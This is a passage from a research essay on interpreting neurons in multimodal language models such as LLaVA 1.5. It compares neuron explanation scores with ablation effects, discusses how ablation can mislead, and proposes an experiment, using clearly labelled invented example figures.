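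Zhao and colleagues select neurons by comparing how often each one fires for different cultures. A neuron that fires on 30% of tokens for one culture and 12% for the runner-up has a margin of 18 percentage points. They set the neurons with the largest margins for a culture to zero, then asked the model new questions about that culture and the others. They measured accuracy and also counted how many answers changed, since a model can switch from one wrong answer to another without affecting accuracy. They report that removing a culture's neurons disproportionately harmed answers about that culture and had limited effects on answers about others.

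A culture label is a kind of explanation, because it describes what the neuron responds to. But Zhao and colleagues didn't test how well the label predicts activations on new images, and they removed up to 1% of the neurons at a time.

### Importance and meaning in an earlier study

None of these studies compares the importance of individual neurons with the quality of their explanations. *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Fang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) makes the closest comparison, using two models that generate both text and images. Its method, NAM, traces a generated picture back to individual neurons. If the picture shows a dog on a lawn, for example, a segmentation model marks the dog so that the lawn doesn't affect the result.

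Each neuron was described by the words it makes more likely, and those words were scored on how well they matched the images and captions. Among the neurons that matter for text, those chosen by NAM scored 0.56 against the input image. Those chosen by activation alone scored almost the same, while those chosen by their causal effect on the output scored 0.26. For a picture of a girl riding a horse, NAM chose a neuron that promotes "horses", while the causal method chose one that promotes "vehicles" and "trucks".

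Fang and colleagues take the mismatch as a weakness of the causal method. It could also mean that some neurons with a large effect have no obvious connection to the subject of the picture. The comparison can't show which interpretation is right, because NAM's score for text favours neurons that promote the right word, which makes a good match likely. Also, the words a neuron promotes describe its output, whereas a simulation score tests a description of its input.

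The activation-swapping tests by Huang and colleagues are more direct evidence, but they were run on GPT-2 XL. It is unknown whether explanations are equally poor guides to a visual neuron's importance.

### Four possible results

A neuron with a high simulation score and a large ablation effect is the easiest to interpret. The well-explained neuron for trains in layer 0 of LLaVA 1.5 might be an example, but nobody has published the ablation. If the model stopped recognising trains with that neuron removed, both tests would support the same interpretation.

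An explanation can also score highly when the neuron has no effect on the model's answer. For example, a visual neuron in LLaVA 1.5's last block could fire on exactly the patches that show dogs, but its output on those patches can't affect the text.

The five neurons that stop LLaVA 1.5 when disabled probably have low explanation scores, despite their large effect on the model's answers. Nobody has published explanations or scores for them, but the same five are necessary for describing dogs, cups and trains, and for responding to text without an image, so a phrase that names a visible object is unlikely to predict their activations well. Researchers who examined only well-explained neurons would overlook them.

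Most visual neurons may have both a low explanation score and a small effect on the model's answers. Their explanation scores are low on average, and removing 3,500 random neurons lowers LLaVA 1.5's question-answering score by less than 1%, so a typical neuron can hardly have much effect by itself. We learn the least about a neuron from this combination, because the neuron may do nothing useful, or it may have a clear role that GPT-4o described badly and that other neurons can take over.

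### How ablation can mislead

Setting a neuron to zero can put the model in a state that never occurs normally. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 39 and 41. It carries almost no information about the image, but later layers may depend on it being near 40, so setting it to zero could break them. Replacing the activation with its mean would change it by no more than about 1. Lu and colleagues chose neurons with very large activations, so repeating their test with the mean would show whether the model depends on the information in those neurons or only on their usual level. But using the mean gives a neuron that responds to lamps a weak activation on every patch, including those without lamps.

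A neuron can look unimportant when other neurons can do the same job. In an invented example, a model has two neurons that detect lamps and answers 80% of questions about lamps correctly. Removing either neuron alone lowers its accuracy to 79%, but removing both lowers it to 55%. The separate drops add up to 2 percentage points, while the two neurons together account for 25.

The results for LLaVA 1.5 confirm that the effects of removing neurons don't add up. Wang and colleagues divided the top 1% of neurons for question answering into eight groups, according to which other tasks the neurons matter for. Removing each group separately lowers the score by amounts that add up to 22.6%, but removing them all at once lowers it by 27.3%. For captioning, the separate effects add up to 27.8%, but the joint effect is only 19.8%. How much a neuron matters therefore depends on which others are removed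 with it.

A neuron's importance also depends on the task and the images. One group of neurons in LLaVA 1.5 matters for answering questions, reading text and captioning. Removing it lowered the captioning score by 14.3%, but by only 4.4% when Wang and colleagues covered the written text in the photographs. These neurons would have looked much less important in a test on photographs without writing.

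If a test is too narrow, general damage to a model can look like the loss of one specific ability. If Lu and colleagues had used only photographs of dogs, their five neurons would have seemed essential for recognising dogs. The CLIP score would have supported this conclusion, because it falls both when the model describes the wrong object and when it writes nonsense. They could tell that the damage was general only because they also tested other categories and prompts without images.

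### The missing experiment

Researchers could measure a simulation score and an ablation effect for each of several hundred visual neurons in LLaVA 1.5, excluding those in the last block. They would need separate sets of photographs for writing the explanations, scoring them and testing the ablations. Otherwise, an accidental feature of a few photographs could influence both measurements.

The ablation test would use questions about the concept named in the explanation and about other things in the same photographs. For a neuron explained as "trains", the model might have to say whether there is a train, and then whether there is a person. Let $d_{named}$ be the average fall in the log-probability of the correct answer for questions about the named concept, and $d_{other}$ the average fall for the other questions. The specific effect is

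$$d_{named} - d_{other}$$

Answer probabilities are a better measure than accuracy here because removing one neuron will rarely change an answer. "Yes" should be the correct answer equally often in both sets of questions. Otherwise, an ablation that only makes the model answer "no" more often could look like the loss of one concept.

Invented results for four neurons show why both measures are necessary:

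| Explanation | Simulation score | $d_{named}$ | $d_{other}$ | Specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "trains" | 0.70 | 0.050 | 0.004 | 0.046 |
| "dogs" | 0.65 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| "cups" | 0.05 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.000 |
| "cakes" | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.028 |

The neuron for trains passes both tests. The neuron for dogs has a good explanation, but removing it alone barely changes the model's answers. Removing the neuron for cups makes the answers much worse, but questions about cups suffer no more than others, so the result doesn't support its explanation. The neuron for cakes has a low score but mainly affects answers about cakes, so its explanation may be roughly right and the simulator may have outlined the wrong area.

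The researchers could then calculate the correlation between the simulation score and the specific effect across all the neurons. With 800 neurons, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.035, so a correlation as weak as 0.1 would be detectable if the individual effects weren't too noisy. They would have to compare neurons in similar layers with similar activation sizes, because a neuron with a larger output can disturb the model more, whatever it responds to.

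Other neurons may compensate when one is removed, so researchers could also remove all the neurons explained as "trains" together and compare the effect with that of removing random groups of visual neurons from the same layers. Repeating the test with activations set to zero and then to their mean would show how much the result depends on the replacement value.

Amplifying the neurons would be a useful check in addition to ablation, because general damage to the model could explain worse answers but is unlikely to explain better ones. Wang and colleagues adjusted the strength of selected neurons in LLaVA 1.5 and raised its question-answering accuracy from 65.2% to 67.3%, while the same adjustment of random neurons raised it only to 65.3%. If amplifying the neurons for trains helped the model recognise partly hidden trains but not partly hidden buses, that result would support the explanation.
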